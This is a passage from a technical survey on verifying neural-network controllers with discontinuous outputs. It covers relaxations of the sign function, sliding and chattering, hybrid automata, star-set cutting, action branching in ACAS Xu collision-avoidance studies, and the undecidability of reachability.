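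Current verifiers often tighten their bounds by searching for the best slope of each line. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, do this for a wide class of activation functions f. They fix a slope m and shift the line up until it clears the function, which gives it the offset

b(m) = max of f(z) − mz, for z between l and h.

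For the sign function and any slope from 0 to −2/l, this maximum is 1, at z = 0. Changing the slope therefore only rotates the upper line about (0, 1), and the lower line rotates about (0, −1) in the same way.

The method of Kern and colleagues requires either a Lipschitz constant or a formula for the points where the function has a given slope. The sign function has no Lipschitz constant, and its slope is zero almost everywhere. This obstacle looks minor, because the method uses the Lipschitz constant to build a piecewise-linear envelope around a curved function, and the sign function is already piecewise linear. Since the method allows the envelope to jump, the sign function could serve as its own envelope. The slope search would then work, but the gap at zero would still be 2.

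A badly chosen slope can give a looser bound than the plain interval. Fast verifiers typically allow one upper and one lower line per neuron, and Amir and colleagues use the two sloping sides of the trapezoid. If N ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, the upper line is 1 + 20z, which reaches 7 at z = 0.3. On its own, this line allows an action seven times as strong as the strongest the controller can give.

### How many cells stay on the surface

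Splitting confines the problem to the cells that the surface crosses. If a tool divides an n-dimensional box of states into m cells along each axis, it produces mⁿ cells. A flat surface that runs all the way across the box meets every column of cells, so it crosses at least about mⁿ⁻¹ cells.

The largest number of cells a hyperplane can cross isn't much higher. In a two-dimensional grid with m cells along each axis, a line crosses at most 2m − 1 cells. For a plane in three dimensions, *Piercing the chessboard* (2021) cites an upper bound of 9m²/4 + 2m + 1. *Cells in the box and a hyperplane* (Bárány and Frankl, 2020) proves that for large m the maximum in n dimensions is close to V·mⁿ⁻¹, where V is a constant between √n and √(2n). With 100 cells along each axis, a line crosses at most 199 of 10,000 squares, and a plane at most 22,701 of a million cubes.

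The crossed cells thus take up a shrinking share of the box, but their number grows. In six dimensions, halving the cells along every axis multiplies the number of crossed cells by roughly 32. The tool still has to allow for both actions in each of them, and a proof has to succeed for every cell. The switching surface of a trained network can also consist of many pieces. For a ReLU network the pieces are flat, and the limits above apply to each one separately.

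These figures are for a single reading of the state. A cell that starts well away from the surface can reach it later, and in the running example it normally does. While the cart is slower than 1, the controller pushes it towards the line x1 + x2 = 0 from both sides, so starting from smaller cells cannot keep the cart away from the line.

### A steep slope instead of a jump

One could replace the sign function with tanh(kz) for a large k, which is continuous with Lipschitz constant k. If only the analysis uses the replacement, the half-jump bound applies, as it does to any continuous function. The tool must then add an error of 1 near the surface, or its proof will not cover the controller that is actually running. If the physical controller computes tanh(kz), the tool can analyse it directly, and the main concern is the size of k.

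The table gives the smallest possible gap between two parallel lines that enclose each function on a range around zero.

| Range of z | ReLU | tanh(100z) | sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 2 |
| −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 2 |
| −0.001 to 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 2 |

On wide ranges, tanh(100z) is almost as hard to enclose as a jump. The gap shrinks rapidly once the range narrows to about 1/k, and on the narrowest range in the table it is smaller than the gap for ReLU.

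Polynomials in z have a further problem. The Taylor series of tanh(w) around zero converges only for |w| below π/2, because the function has singularities at ±iπ/2. The series of tanh(kz) therefore converges only for |z| below π/(2k), about 0.016 for k = 100. At z = 0.02, slightly outside this range, the true value is 0.96. The first term gives 2, the first two give −0.67, the first three 3.6 and the first four −3.3, so a higher degree makes the approximation worse.

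Expanding around a different point does not help much. The same two singularities limit a series centred at z = 0.1, so it converges only to about 0.001 beyond zero. A Taylor model remains sound in all these cases because its error interval covers the polynomial's approximation error, but the interval becomes large unless the tool uses very short ranges near the surface.

Bernstein polynomials converge to every continuous function, but slowly if the function is steep. On the range from −0.2 to 0.2, ReachNN's formula needs a degree of about 40,000 to guarantee an error below 0.1 for tanh(100z). Its sampling method can use a lower degree but needs a very fine grid. For the controller −tanh(100(x1 + x2)) on a box with sides of 0.4 and 0.2, the grid needs 32 million cells for a precision of 0.01. Replacing the 100 with 1,000 would increase that to 3.2 billion.

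### Two periods of the running example

Return to the sign rule, with a control period of 0.1 seconds. The cart starts at rest, with x1 anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3. In one period, a constant action u takes the state from (x1, x2) to

(x1 + 0.1 x2 + 0.005 u, x2 + 0.1 u).

Since x2 = 0 at the start, N(x) = x1. Carts that start at or to the right of zero get the action −1. After one period, they lie between −0.005 and 0.295 and have velocity −0.1. Carts that start to the left of zero get the action +1 and end up between −0.095 and 0.005 with velocity +0.1. The true reachable set is then two separate line segments. A tool that allows any action from −1 to 1 computes a box, with x1 from −0.105 to 0.305 and x2 from −0.1 to 0.1.

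Much of this box is empty because a box is connected, so it cannot contain both segments without also containing states between them, such as those with zero velocity. The same is true of every zonotope, polynomial zonotope and single Taylor model, because each is the image of a box under a continuous function. This matters most when the controller chooses between two ways around an obstacle. If some trajectories pass on the left and others on the right, a connected enclosure of both groups as they pass also contains positions inside the obstacle.

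In the second period, the carts that moved right all have x1 + x2 > 0 and get −1. The carts that moved left divide again, at x1 = 0.1. This gives three branches:

| Starting position | First action | Second action | Position after 0.2 s | Velocity after 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 to 0.3 | −1 | −1 | 0.085 to 0.28 | −0.2 |
| 0 to 0.105 | −1 | +1 | −0.01 to 0.095 | 0 |
| −0.1 to 0 | +1 | −1 | −0.09 to 0.01 | 0 |

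No cart gets +1 twice, so the highest velocity after two periods is 0. The box calculation doesn't exclude two +1 actions in a row, because its box after one period extends to both sides of the switching line and so again allows every action from −1 to 1. After two periods, the box covers positions from −0.12 to 0.32 and velocities from −0.2 to 0.2. If the safety property limits rightward speed to 0.15 during the first 0.2 seconds, the verdict is unknown, even though the cart never moves right faster than 0.1.

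Smaller cells do not prevent this overestimate. Among carts that start within some tiny distance of zero, those to the right get −1 and then +1, and those to the left get +1 and then −1, so after two periods all of them have velocity exactly 0. The box calculation still gives a velocity range of −0.2 to 0.2. If the starting distance is less than 0.01, the real carts return to their starting states every four periods and their speed never exceeds 0.1, while the computed velocity range widens by 0.1 in each direction every period and reaches −1 to 1 after one second.

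A sloped relaxation does better, if the tool also keeps track of the error. Let the symbol e1, between −1 and 1, stand for the unknown first action of a cart that starts very close to zero. After one period the velocity is 0.1 e1 and N is about 0.105 e1. On this range one can enclose sign(N) by N/0.105 + e2, where e2 is a new symbol between −1 and 1. The second action is then −e1 − e2, and the velocity after two periods is

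0.1 e1 + 0.1(−e1 − e2) = −0.1 e2.

The first error has cancelled, and the velocity range is −0.1 to 0.1, half as wide as before. If the tool keeps using the same slope and adds a new symbol every period, the enclosure stays bounded, with velocities always between about −0.2 and 0.2. In effect, the tool analyses a stable linear controller with a disturbance of up to 1.

The improvement depends on the slope. With horizontal lines, or with the steepest slope the range permits, the velocity range after two periods is still −0.2 to 0.2. Even the full trapezoid gives a range no narrower than −0.1 to 0.1, because it allows a first action of 0, which the real controller never gives. If the goal is a velocity within 0.05 of zero after two periods, the proof fails for every cell around zero, however small, although every cart in the cell stops exactly. The proof succeeds if the tool follows the two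 actions separately.

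## Switching in continuous time

So far, the network has read the state once per period. Suppose instead that it acts continuously, as an analogue relay does, and the action changes the moment the state crosses the switching surface. The loop then follows

x' = f(x, g(N(x))),

and the right-hand side jumps wherever the selection rule g does. It is therefore not Lipschitz continuous in the state, and the Picard–Lindelöf theorem no longer applies.

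In the running example, the equation has no solution from some starting states. The value N = x1 + x2 changes at the rate N' = x2 + u, which is x2 − 1 where N ≥ 0 and x2 + 1 where N < 0. While |x2| is below 1, N falls on the positive side of the line N = 0 and rises on the negative side, so both actions push the cart back to the line. A cart that starts on the line at (0.5, −0.5) cannot leave it in either direction, because it would have to move against that push. It cannot stay on the line either, because the rule assigns u = −1 there, which would make N fall at an initial rate of 1.5.

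### Filippov solutions and sliding

The usual solution comes from the Soviet mathematician Aleksei Filippov, who replaced the single velocity at each state with a set of velocities. The set contains the limits of the loop's velocities at nearby states as those states approach the given one, along with all weighted averages of these limits. The construction ignores sets of states with zero volume, so the action that the rule assigns exactly on the surface makes no difference. A Filippov solution is a continuous curve whose velocity belongs to this set at almost every moment. Away from the surface, the set contains only the ordinary velocity, so the definition agrees with the ordinary one there.

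On the line, the cart's set contains every acceleration from −1 to 1. A cart that stays on the line must have N' = x2 + u = 0, so its effective input is

u = −x2,

which lies in the allowed range whenever |x2| ≤ 1. The cart then moves along the line towards the origin, with x1' = −x1 and x2' = −x2. Control theorists call this motion sliding. From (0.5, −0.5), the cart reaches (0.184, −0.184) after one second. The controller itself only ever outputs −1 or +1, so a tool that follows just these two actions misses the motion.

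One can think of the effective input as the average of very fast switching. At x2 = −0.5 it is 0.5, as if the controller output spent three quarters of the time at +1 and one quarter at −1.

The averaging applies to velocities, and averaging the actions instead gives the same result only if the plant is linear in u. Suppose the cart's motor heats at the rate u². Both actions give a rate of 1, so the motor heats at that rate throughout the slide. Using the effective input instead would give a rate of x2², or 0.25 at the start, and a proof based on that figure could miss an overheating motor.

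Sliding occurs only where both actions push towards the surface. If the cart reaches the line with a speed above 1, both actions carry it across in the same direction. If the two actions were swapped, both would push away from the line at low speed. A cart on the line could then leave immediately on either side or stay for any length of time before leaving. All of these are Filippov solutions, so Filippov's definition restores the existence of solutions but not their uniqueness, and an enclosure has to contain every one of them.

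### Chattering and Zeno behaviour

A sampled controller cannot slide. It overshoots the surface, notices at the next reading, and comes back. With a period of T, a cart that is near the line and slower than 1 stays in the band where

|x1 + x2| ≤ 2T + T²/2,

which is 0.205 for T = 0.1 and about 0.02 for T = 0.01. As the period shrinks, the band closes on the line and the sampled motion approaches the slide. The actions do not approach anything, since they keep jumping between −1 and +1, only faster.

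With T = 0.1, the cart that starts at (0.5, −0.5) gets the action −1 three times and +1 seven times in the first second, and ends at (0.15, −0.1). Its speed reaches 0.6, while the sliding cart never exceeds 0.5, so the sampled loop violates a speed limit of 0.55 that the continuous-time loop satisfies. Conversely, the sampled cart is within 0.16 of the origin after one second, and the sliding cart is not. A proof that one loop has a property does not establish it for the other unless the proof includes a bound on the difference between them.

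In the long run, the sliding cart settles at the origin, but the sampled cart never comes to rest because its velocity changes by exactly 0.1 in every period.

This rapid switching near a surface is called chattering. It wastes energy, wears out actuators and can excite vibrations that the plant model leaves out. Engineers often suppress it with a boundary layer, a thin zone around the surface in which a steep but continuous control law replaces the jump. Another remedy is hysteresis, which separates the condition for switching on from the condition for switching off. *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023), a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen, uses a thermostat of this kind. The thermostat may turn the heater off once the room reaches 22 °C and on once the room cools to 18 °C. The room takes time to cross the four degrees between these thresholds, which limits how often the heater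 can switch.

Zeno behaviour, also called chattering in optimal control (as in the earlier remark about singular arcs), means infinitely many switches in a finite time. The cart shows it under a controller with four fixed actions, which accelerates against the cart's displacement at strength 1 while the cart moves away from x1 = 0 and at strength 0.25 while it returns. A cart that starts at x1 = 0 with velocity 1 takes one second to stop, at x1 = 0.5, and two more to come back, now with speed 0.5. It then crosses to the other side, and each later excursion takes half as long as the one before. After 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 seconds, the cart is at rest at the origin, having switched infinitely often. A tool that processes one switch at a time would never reach t = 6 seconds. Under sample-and-hold this cannot happen, because the action changes at most once per period.

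### One mode for each action

Hybrid automata are classically used to represent switching, although Verisig uses one to represent the layers of a network. Each action gets its own mode, in which the plant follows f(x, u) with u fixed. Each mode has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton is in that mode. For the cart, the mode with u = −1 has the invariant N ≥ 0, the mode with u = +1 has N ≤ 0, and the guards in both directions are N = 0. The plant's state doesn't change during a switch. An argmax controller with k actions needs k modes and up to k(k − 1) transitions. The automaton can move from action i to action j where their scores tie and no other score is higher.

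Within a mode the input is constant, so the ordinary flowpipe methods work well. The difficulty is the crossing, because trajectories from different starting points reach the guard at different times. Suppose that the cart starts at rest with x1 between 0.9 and 1.1. It accelerates to the left and meets the line after

t = √(1 + 2x1) − 1

seconds, where x1 is the starting position. This is between 0.673 and 0.789 seconds. With time steps of 0.01 seconds, 12 consecutive flowpipe segments touch the guard. The tool intersects each of them with the guard and gets 12 starting sets for the next mode. If each of these led to 12 more at the following switch, there would be 1,728 after three switches. Jiang describes the standard remedy, which is to enclose several of the sets, or all of them, in a single larger one. This keeps the number of flowpipes down but makes the enclosure less precise.

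The two-mode automaton has a more basic problem with the cart, because it can switch modes any number of times without time advancing. The carts reach the line at speeds between 0.673 and 0.789, which is slow enough for sliding. As soon as the automaton enters the mode with u = +1, N starts to rise and violates the invariant, so the automaton must switch back, and the same happens in the other mode. A tool that stops after a fixed number of switches would find no states beyond 0.789 seconds. If the tool treated that result as complete, it would report every later unsafe state as unreachable.

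One solution is to add a third mode for the slide, with x1' = x2, x2' = −x2 and the invariant N = 0, |x2| ≤ 1. This makes the analysis easy. After one second, all the carts are on the line, at positions between 0.486 and 0.639. A set of starting positions from 1.4 to 1.6 would need one more branch, because carts that start to the right of 1.5 reach the line at a speed above 1 and cross it before turning back.

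Alternatively, the tool can allow every weighted average of the two velocities in a thin zone around the surface. This covers sliding without a special mode, even if nobody has worked out in advance where sliding occurs. The enclosure is coarser, however, because inside the zone the tool has to allow for the cart accelerating in either direction.

### Guards that a network defines

The cart's guard is a straight line, and cutting a star set or a polytope along a line takes little computation. With a trained network, the guard is the set of states where N(x) = 0, which has no known short formula. The tool has to bound N on every flowpipe segment to check whether the segment can touch the guard. If the bounds include zero, they still don't show where in the segment the guard lies, so the tool must pass the whole segment on to the next mode unless it computes the guard itself.

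Bounding the network on every segment usually takes much more computation than bounding it once per period. Jiang considered continuous interaction, in which the program would call the network analysis each time it produced a new segment, but rejected it because it would take too much computation.

For ReLU networks, the switching surface can be computed exactly in advance. A ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into polyhedra and on each one the network multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant. *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation of Neural Network* (García Soto and Prabhakar, 2025) computes this division one layer at a time. For each neuron in a layer, the algorithm splits each region according to the sign of the neuron's input and discards any empty pieces.

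The algorithm then combines the layers. If one layer maps x to Ax + b on a region P, and the next maps y to Cy + d on a region Q, the combination maps x to CAx + Cb + d on the part of P that the first layer sends into Q. The algorithm can combine adjacent layers in any order without changing the result, so it can work on several pairs at once. If retraining changes only one layer, the algorithm needs to repeat just the combinations that include that layer.

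For a plant that is linear and moves in discrete steps, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), the closed loop becomes a switched affine system. If the network is Cᵢx + dᵢ on region Pᵢ, then

x(k+1) = (A + BCᵢ)x(k) + Bdᵢ for x(k) in Pᵢ.

The network has disappeared without any approximation, and existing methods for switched systems can take over.

The running time depends mainly on the number of regions, which is hard to predict from the size of the network. García Soto and Prabhakar tested randomly generated networks, including several with five layers of at most seven neurons. One of these had 10 regions and took about half a second, while another had 12,787 regions and took 138 seconds. The second network had far fewer regions than its theoretical limit of 268 million, but these networks are tiny compared with the cart-pole network described earlier, with a push of ±10, which has 84 hidden neurons.

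García Soto and Prabhakar's controllers are continuous because the last layer also ends in a ReLU. A bang-bang version would omit that final ReLU and cut each region once more, along the plane Cᵢx + dᵢ = 0, which at most doubles the number of regions. The action is constant on each resulting region, and the switching surface consists of the flat pieces made by these cuts. With argmax over k scores, each original region divides into at most k parts.

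The sampled version of the running example fits this form exactly, with two regions and

x1(k+1) = x1(k) + T x2(k) + (T²/2)u(k),
x2(k+1) = x2(k) + T u(k).

The equations describe the cart only at the sampling instants, so a safety proof must treat the time in between separately. The translation gives the location of the switching surface, so the tool can split a set of states there rather than at an estimated location, but the jump remains. A nonlinear plant generally has no exact translation of this kind.

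Jiang's thesis does the opposite and replaces the guards of a hybrid automaton with a network. The thermostat example drops the guards and invariants, keeping only the two differential equations for heating and cooling. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of ten neurons reads the temperature and the current mode at fixed intervals, and a step function rounds its output to 0 (off) or 15 (on). Because the network reads the mode, it can learn to keep the heater in its current mode between 18 and 22 °C. Its output was correct on 98.4% of 3,750 test samples, so a proof for the original automaton would not automatically cover the network.

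Because switches can occur only at known times, the tool no longer has to search for guard crossings. The algorithm analyzes the ReLU layers exactly but handles the step function coarsely. When the possible outputs lie on both sides of the threshold, it continues the entire set of temperatures under both actions, even though the controller applies only one at each temperature.

In Jiang's test, the room started between 19.5 and 20.5 °C and had to stay between 17 and 23 °C, with a reading every 0.1 time units. The simulated runs were safe, but the enclosure fell below 17 °C between times 0.8 and 1.4, so the verdict was unknown. In simulations with a reading only every 0.5 time units, the controller reacted too late to keep the room within its limits.

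### Two readings of the same benchmark

The competition's results show how much the timing convention can matter. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the first entry of immrax, a tool from the Georgia Institute of Technology. In its simplest form, immrax encloses the states in a box and treats the lower and upper limits of each coordinate as the state of a larger system. The limits move outwards at least as fast as any trajectory at the edge of the box, so one run of the larger system encloses every run of the original. A newer method does something similar with polytopes, and both methods work only with continuous feedback.

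On the single-pendulum problem, this changed the result. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians, and from 0.5 to 1 second the angle must lie between 0 and 1. The network reads the state every 0.05 seconds. Every other tool that solved the problem proved the property, but immrax reported a violation. A simulated run from the upper corner of the initial set failed to bring the angle below 1 in time. Both results can be right because they concern different loops and, as with the cart, the sampled loop can meet a deadline that the continuous one misses. The loops differ only in that the sampled one uses readings up to 0.05 seconds old, so the property must depend on a narrow margin.

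The evidence from the attitude-control problem is less clear. A network controls the rotation of a rigid body, which must avoid an unsafe set for three seconds. Sasaki and colleagues list the immrax run as falsified in their 2026 results table, and in their discussion they include this problem among those where continuous feedback can change the outcome. But their description of the same run says that immrax verified the problem. The 2025 report contains the same contradiction, although its discussion says explicitly that immrax found counterexamples on both problems. The benchmark's description may have contributed to the confusion, since it ends by stating that the aim is to show that the specification does not hold. The 2026 report shows a violating run for the pendulum but only a reachable set for attitude control, so the pendulum is the only well-documented case of a changed verdict.

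The tool immrax verified the property on the other four instances for which its results were reported in 2026, as other tools did under sample-and-hold. All six controllers are continuous, so the changed verdict on the pendulum is caused by the timing of the loop, not by a jump in the control law.

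## Following each possible action separately

Under sample-and-hold, the plant's input is constant during each control period, even when the controller is bang-bang. If the states in a set may receive two different actions, a tool can therefore analyse the set once for each action, with the input held constant, instead of enclosing the jump between the two actions.

In each period, the tool bounds the score of every action over the current set of states and discards the actions that cannot have the highest score anywhere in the set. For each remaining action, it computes a flowpipe, which encloses the plant's motion with that action as a constant input. The tool analyzes each resulting set separately in the next period, so the sets form a tree. A safety property holds if no flowpipe in the tree contains a bad state.

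### Ruling actions out

The simplest test rules out an action if the upper bound on its score is below the lower bound on another action's score. Because this test bounds each score separately, it can fail to rule out an action that the controller never chooses. For example, if two scores are 10x and 10x + 1, for x between 0 and 1, their intervals (0 to 10 and 1 to 11) overlap, although the second score is always higher by 1. A tool that bounds the difference between the scores avoids this problem, and one more linear layer at the end of the network can compute that difference.

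Comparing actions in pairs can still fail to rule out an action that never has the highest score. For example, suppose three actions have scores x, −x and −0.1, for x between −1 and 1. The third action never has the highest score, because the larger of x and −x is at least 0. But it scores higher than the first action when x is below −0.1, and higher than the second when x is above 0.1, so neither pairwise comparison rules it out. The tool has to check whether any state gives the third action a score at least as high as both of the others at once.

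Tools that verify a network in isolation specialise in queries of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, which choose the action with the lowest score. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more to one network each. A tool has 116 seconds for each query, but a closed-loop analysis needs much faster answers because it has to rule out actions for every set in every period.

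If only one action remains (CROWN-Reach has a check for this case), the set needs no branching in that period.

### Sending the whole set down every branch

The simplest version of the algorithm applies every remaining action to the whole set, including states at which the controller would choose something else. This is sound because each real trajectory follows one of the branches. It is also much better than enclosing the jump. For carts that start at rest between −0.1 and 0.3, with a period of 0.1 seconds, N lies between 0.005 and 0.405 after a first action of +1, so the only possible second action is −1. Excluding two +1 actions in a row lets the tool prove the limit of 0.15 on rightward speed that the box calculation left unknown.

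The computed range of positions is still too wide. The carts that actually get −1 twice are between 0.085 and 0.28 after two periods, but whole-set branching gives −0.12 to 0.28 because it also applies −1 to carts that started far to the left.

Splitting removes this error, unlike the error from enclosing the jump. Within a branch the input is constant, so a smaller starting cell leads to a smaller flowpipe. As the cells and the tool's own errors shrink, the enclosure converges to the reachable set of a loop in which the controller may choose any of the tied actions. If that loop satisfies a property with some margin, the tool will prove the property after enough splitting, so the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation.

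### Cutting the set where the scores tie

A tool can avoid the extra states altogether by cutting the set first and giving each action only the states at which it wins. For a ReLU network, this cut can be exact, because on each of the polytopes where the network is affine, the score of action i is a linear function cᵢ·x + dᵢ. Action i wins where

(cᵢ − cⱼ)·x + dᵢ − dⱼ ≥ 0 for every other action j.

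With *a* actions, these are *a* − 1 linear constraints, so each action's piece is also a polytope. The tool only has to compute these pieces for the polytopes that the current set intersects, so it does not need a map of the whole switching surface.

Star sets suit this method well. A star set consists of the states

x = c + s₁v₁ + … + sₘvₘ,

where c is a centre, the v's are fixed vectors, and the symbols s₁, …, sₘ may take any values that satisfy a list of linear constraints. A zonotope is the special case in which the only constraints are that each symbol lies between −1 and 1. To cut a star set along g·x ≤ h, the tool adds one constraint to the list:

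(g·v₁)s₁ + … + (g·vₘ)sₘ ≤ h − g·c.

Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the star set's centre and vectors but not its constraints. At a ReLU neuron whose input z can have either sign, the tool makes two copies of the star set. It adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to the first copy, then adds z ≤ 0 to the second and sets the neuron's output there to zero. These steps are exact apart from rounding. The states and the scores share the same symbols, so a constraint that compares two scores directly restricts the set of states as well.

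Suppose both coordinates of the cart lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so x1 = 0.1 s1 and x2 = 0.1 s2, with s1 and s2 between −1 and 1. The switching line s1 + s2 = 0 cuts this square along its diagonal into two triangles. A star set represents the triangle where the controller's action is −1 by adding the constraint s1 + s2 ≥ 0. Both triangles include the switching line, so the proof holds whichever action the controller takes there.

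A zonotope cannot represent either triangle because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The tool has to enclose the triangle in a larger zonotope, whose area is at least that of the original square. Taylor models have a similar limitation because their symbols range over a box. The natural way to represent a cut is to shrink the box, but the smallest box around either triangle is the whole square. Tools that use zonotopes or Taylor models must accept the extra states, split the square into smaller pieces, or track the constraint separately.

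Exact analysis takes a lot of computation because each ReLU neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of star sets. The slides *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* compare this splitting with using a single set that over-approximates both cases, conclude that neither is always better, and propose combining them. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) tested an exact method on the ten standard ACAS Xu properties, and the method timed out on three networks for one property. The paper also extends the method to networks with step functions, including a thermostat controller.

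The plant can also make the analysis inexact. Under a constant input, a linear plant maps each star set exactly to another star set at the next sampling instant. For a nonlinear plant, the tool has to enclose the motion of each set, and the resulting sets generally contain states that the loop never reaches.

### Branch growth and merging

With a actions and k periods, there are up to aᵏ sequences of actions to follow. The actual number is often smaller. For the carts that start at rest between −0.1 and 0.3, the two versions of the algorithm leave these numbers of branches:

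| Periods | All sequences | Whole-set branching | Exact cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 7 |

Whole-set branching does worse than exact cutting in the fourth period because its sets are wider and more of them cross the switching line. With exact cutting, each branch contains only carts that follow its sequence of actions, so the sets get smaller as their number grows.

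The action sequences can still be too numerous to follow separately. An ACAS Xu encounter that lasts 20 periods, with five possible advisories in each, has 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion. Tools therefore merge branches, as they merge flowpipe segments that cross a guard.

The precision lost by merging depends on which sets the tool combines. After two periods, the two branches in which the carts have stopped cover overlapping positions, so merging them into one range from −0.09 to 0.095 loses no precision.

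Merging branches with different velocities can undo everything gained by following each action separately. If the tool encloses the two whole-set branches in one box after the first period, it gets the same box as if it had allowed every action from −1 to 1.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Clavière and colleagues applied whole-set branching to ACAS Xu in a closed loop. Their algorithm stores each set as a box of aircraft states and the current advisory. In each period, it moves the box under that advisory, then pairs the result with every advisory the network may have chosen for the next period.

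The algorithm bounds the scores using ReluVal, a verifier that passes intervals and symbolic expressions through a network's layers. This gives one interval per score, and the algorithm compares these intervals directly. It can therefore keep advisories that a test on the differences between scores would discard.

Whenever an analysis has more than five boxes, the algorithm merges the two closest boxes that share an advisory, and repeats this until five remain. The limit cannot be lower, because there are five advisories and the algorithm never merges boxes with different ones. Over 20 periods, each starting cell then needs at most 100 one-period simulations of the plant, instead of potentially trillions. But the algorithm uses a crude measure of closeness, the distance between the boxes' centres, calculated from positions in feet and headings in radians without rescaling. A heading difference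 of one radian, or 57 degrees, therefore counts the same as a position difference of one foot, so the algorithm may merge boxes with very different headings.

In the study, both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, the protected aircraft at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The intruder flies straight and first appears somewhere on a circle of radius 8,000 feet around the protected aircraft. Coming within 500 feet counts as a collision. A single box around the circle would contain its centre, where the aircraft have already collided, so Clavière and colleagues divided the circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's possible headings on each arc into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 starting cells. When the proof failed for a cell, they split it into eight and tried again, at most twice in a row.

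The analysis took about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores and proved 90.3% of the initial states safe. This percentage is not the probability of a safe encounter. When the intruder approached from the left or right, the analysis proved about 75% of the initial states safe, compared with 85 to 100% for other directions, and took roughly 50 times as long or more.

Whether the other 9.7% of the initial states are safe is unknown. Some proofs may have failed because of wide boxes or merging, and others because the aircraft can collide. Clavière and colleagues left the search for collisions to future work. Bak and Tran later used a different method and found the compressed networks unsafe even under favourable assumptions such as perfect sensors, so some of the unproved states may well be dangerous.

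In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combine two existing tools for the same problem. The verifier nnenum determines which advisories are possible on a set of states. It starts with a fast over-approximation and splits at individual ReLU neurons where that is too coarse. Verse, a Python library for scenarios with several interacting vehicles, then computes the aircraft's motion under each advisory. The algorithm repeatedly takes a set from a queue, computes its motion, checks it for safety, and adds a new entry for every possible advisory. It does not cut the sets at ties or merge them.

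The analysis covers two encounters with one-second periods. In both, the protected aircraft can start anywhere on a line 2,000 feet long, while the intruder has a single starting position about 50,000 feet away. None of the computed flowpipes meets the intruder's path in the slower encounter, which lasts 96 seconds, but about half do in the faster one, which lasts 100 seconds. An intersection does not establish a collision, since the two aircraft may cross the same point at different times.

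This evidence is weaker than that of Clavière and colleagues, even for the slower encounter. Verse estimates from simulations how far apart nearby trajectories can drift, and the resulting bound is only probably correct, so a conclusion based on it isn't strictly a proof. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also give no running times. Five advisories over 96 periods could produce up to about 10⁶⁷ sequences, so it would be useful to know how many branches actually arose.

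The two studies use such different speeds, distances and durations that their results cannot show how the methods compare. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed standard closed-loop ACAS Xu problems, some with a simple model of aircraft motion and others with a model of an F-16. They evaluated the problems with random simulations, which indicate how close each problem is to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

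One can also reduce branching by ignoring the network's choice in states where every possible advisory leaves the aircraft safe. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* uses reachability analysis to find the critical states, where the choice of action determines future safety. Exhaustively checking the network on these states then guarantees safety for a large part of the state space.

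Recent work on general closed-loop verification also aims to reduce the search. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch-and-bound, which computes bounds and splits the problem further where they are too loose. In one of its test problems, a cart with a rotating weight, the controller is a ReLU network with a linear output layer, so its output is continuous. The method replaces the differential equation with fixed steps of Euler's method. Its proofs therefore apply to the approximated loop at discrete instants, and a proof for the original plant would need a bound on the difference between the two systems.

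### What no algorithm can decide

All of these methods analyse a fixed number of periods. Without such a limit, no algorithm can decide for every neural-network control system whether it ever reaches a given target set. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) by building a network that runs arbitrary computer programs.

The programs run on a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose memory is two whole numbers, called counters. A program is a numbered list of instructions, each of which adds one to a counter, subtracts one from a counter (unless it is already zero), jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops.

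The state of the control loop consists of three numbers, the current line p and the two counters. In each period, the network reads them and outputs their values after one instruction. The plant simply adopts the network's output as its new state. To find out whether the program is on line ℓ, the network can compute

r = max(0, p − ℓ + 1),
a = max(0, r − 2 max(0, r − 1)).

For whole numbers, a is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. If line ℓ says to add one to the counter c, the network adds a to both c and p. This carries out the instruction when the program is on line ℓ and changes nothing when it is elsewhere. For subtraction, the new counter is max(0, c − a). A jump to line m if c is zero can take the form

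p + a + (m − ℓ − 1) · max(0, a − c).

This gives m if c is zero, and the next line otherwise. The network has one such block for every instruction, and its last layer combines their results.

The loop starts from the single state (0, 0, 0), and the target set contains all states in which p is the line number of the stop instruction. The loop reaches the target if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could decide reachability for all such loops could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Schilling and Zimmermann need only whole-number weights and six hidden layers, and they show that one hidden layer is enough if the network may have more inputs and outputs.

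The network in this proof is continuous, so the result does not depend on jumps in the output. A bang-bang output does not make the problem easier either. Schilling and Zimmermann also cite an earlier encoding of two-counter machines in loops controlled by decision trees, which select an action through a series of tests such as x ≤ c. A simple version shows why finitely many actions are enough to encode such a machine. Let the plant be x' = u, with a control period of one second, so that each action adds a fixed vector to the state. The tree tests which line the program is on and, if necessary, whether a counter is zero, and then selects the vector that carries out the instruction. The number of vectors a program needs is fixed, however large its counters become. A ReLU network with argmax can make the same choices, because the states that matter consist of whole numbers and the scores can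 change gradually between them.

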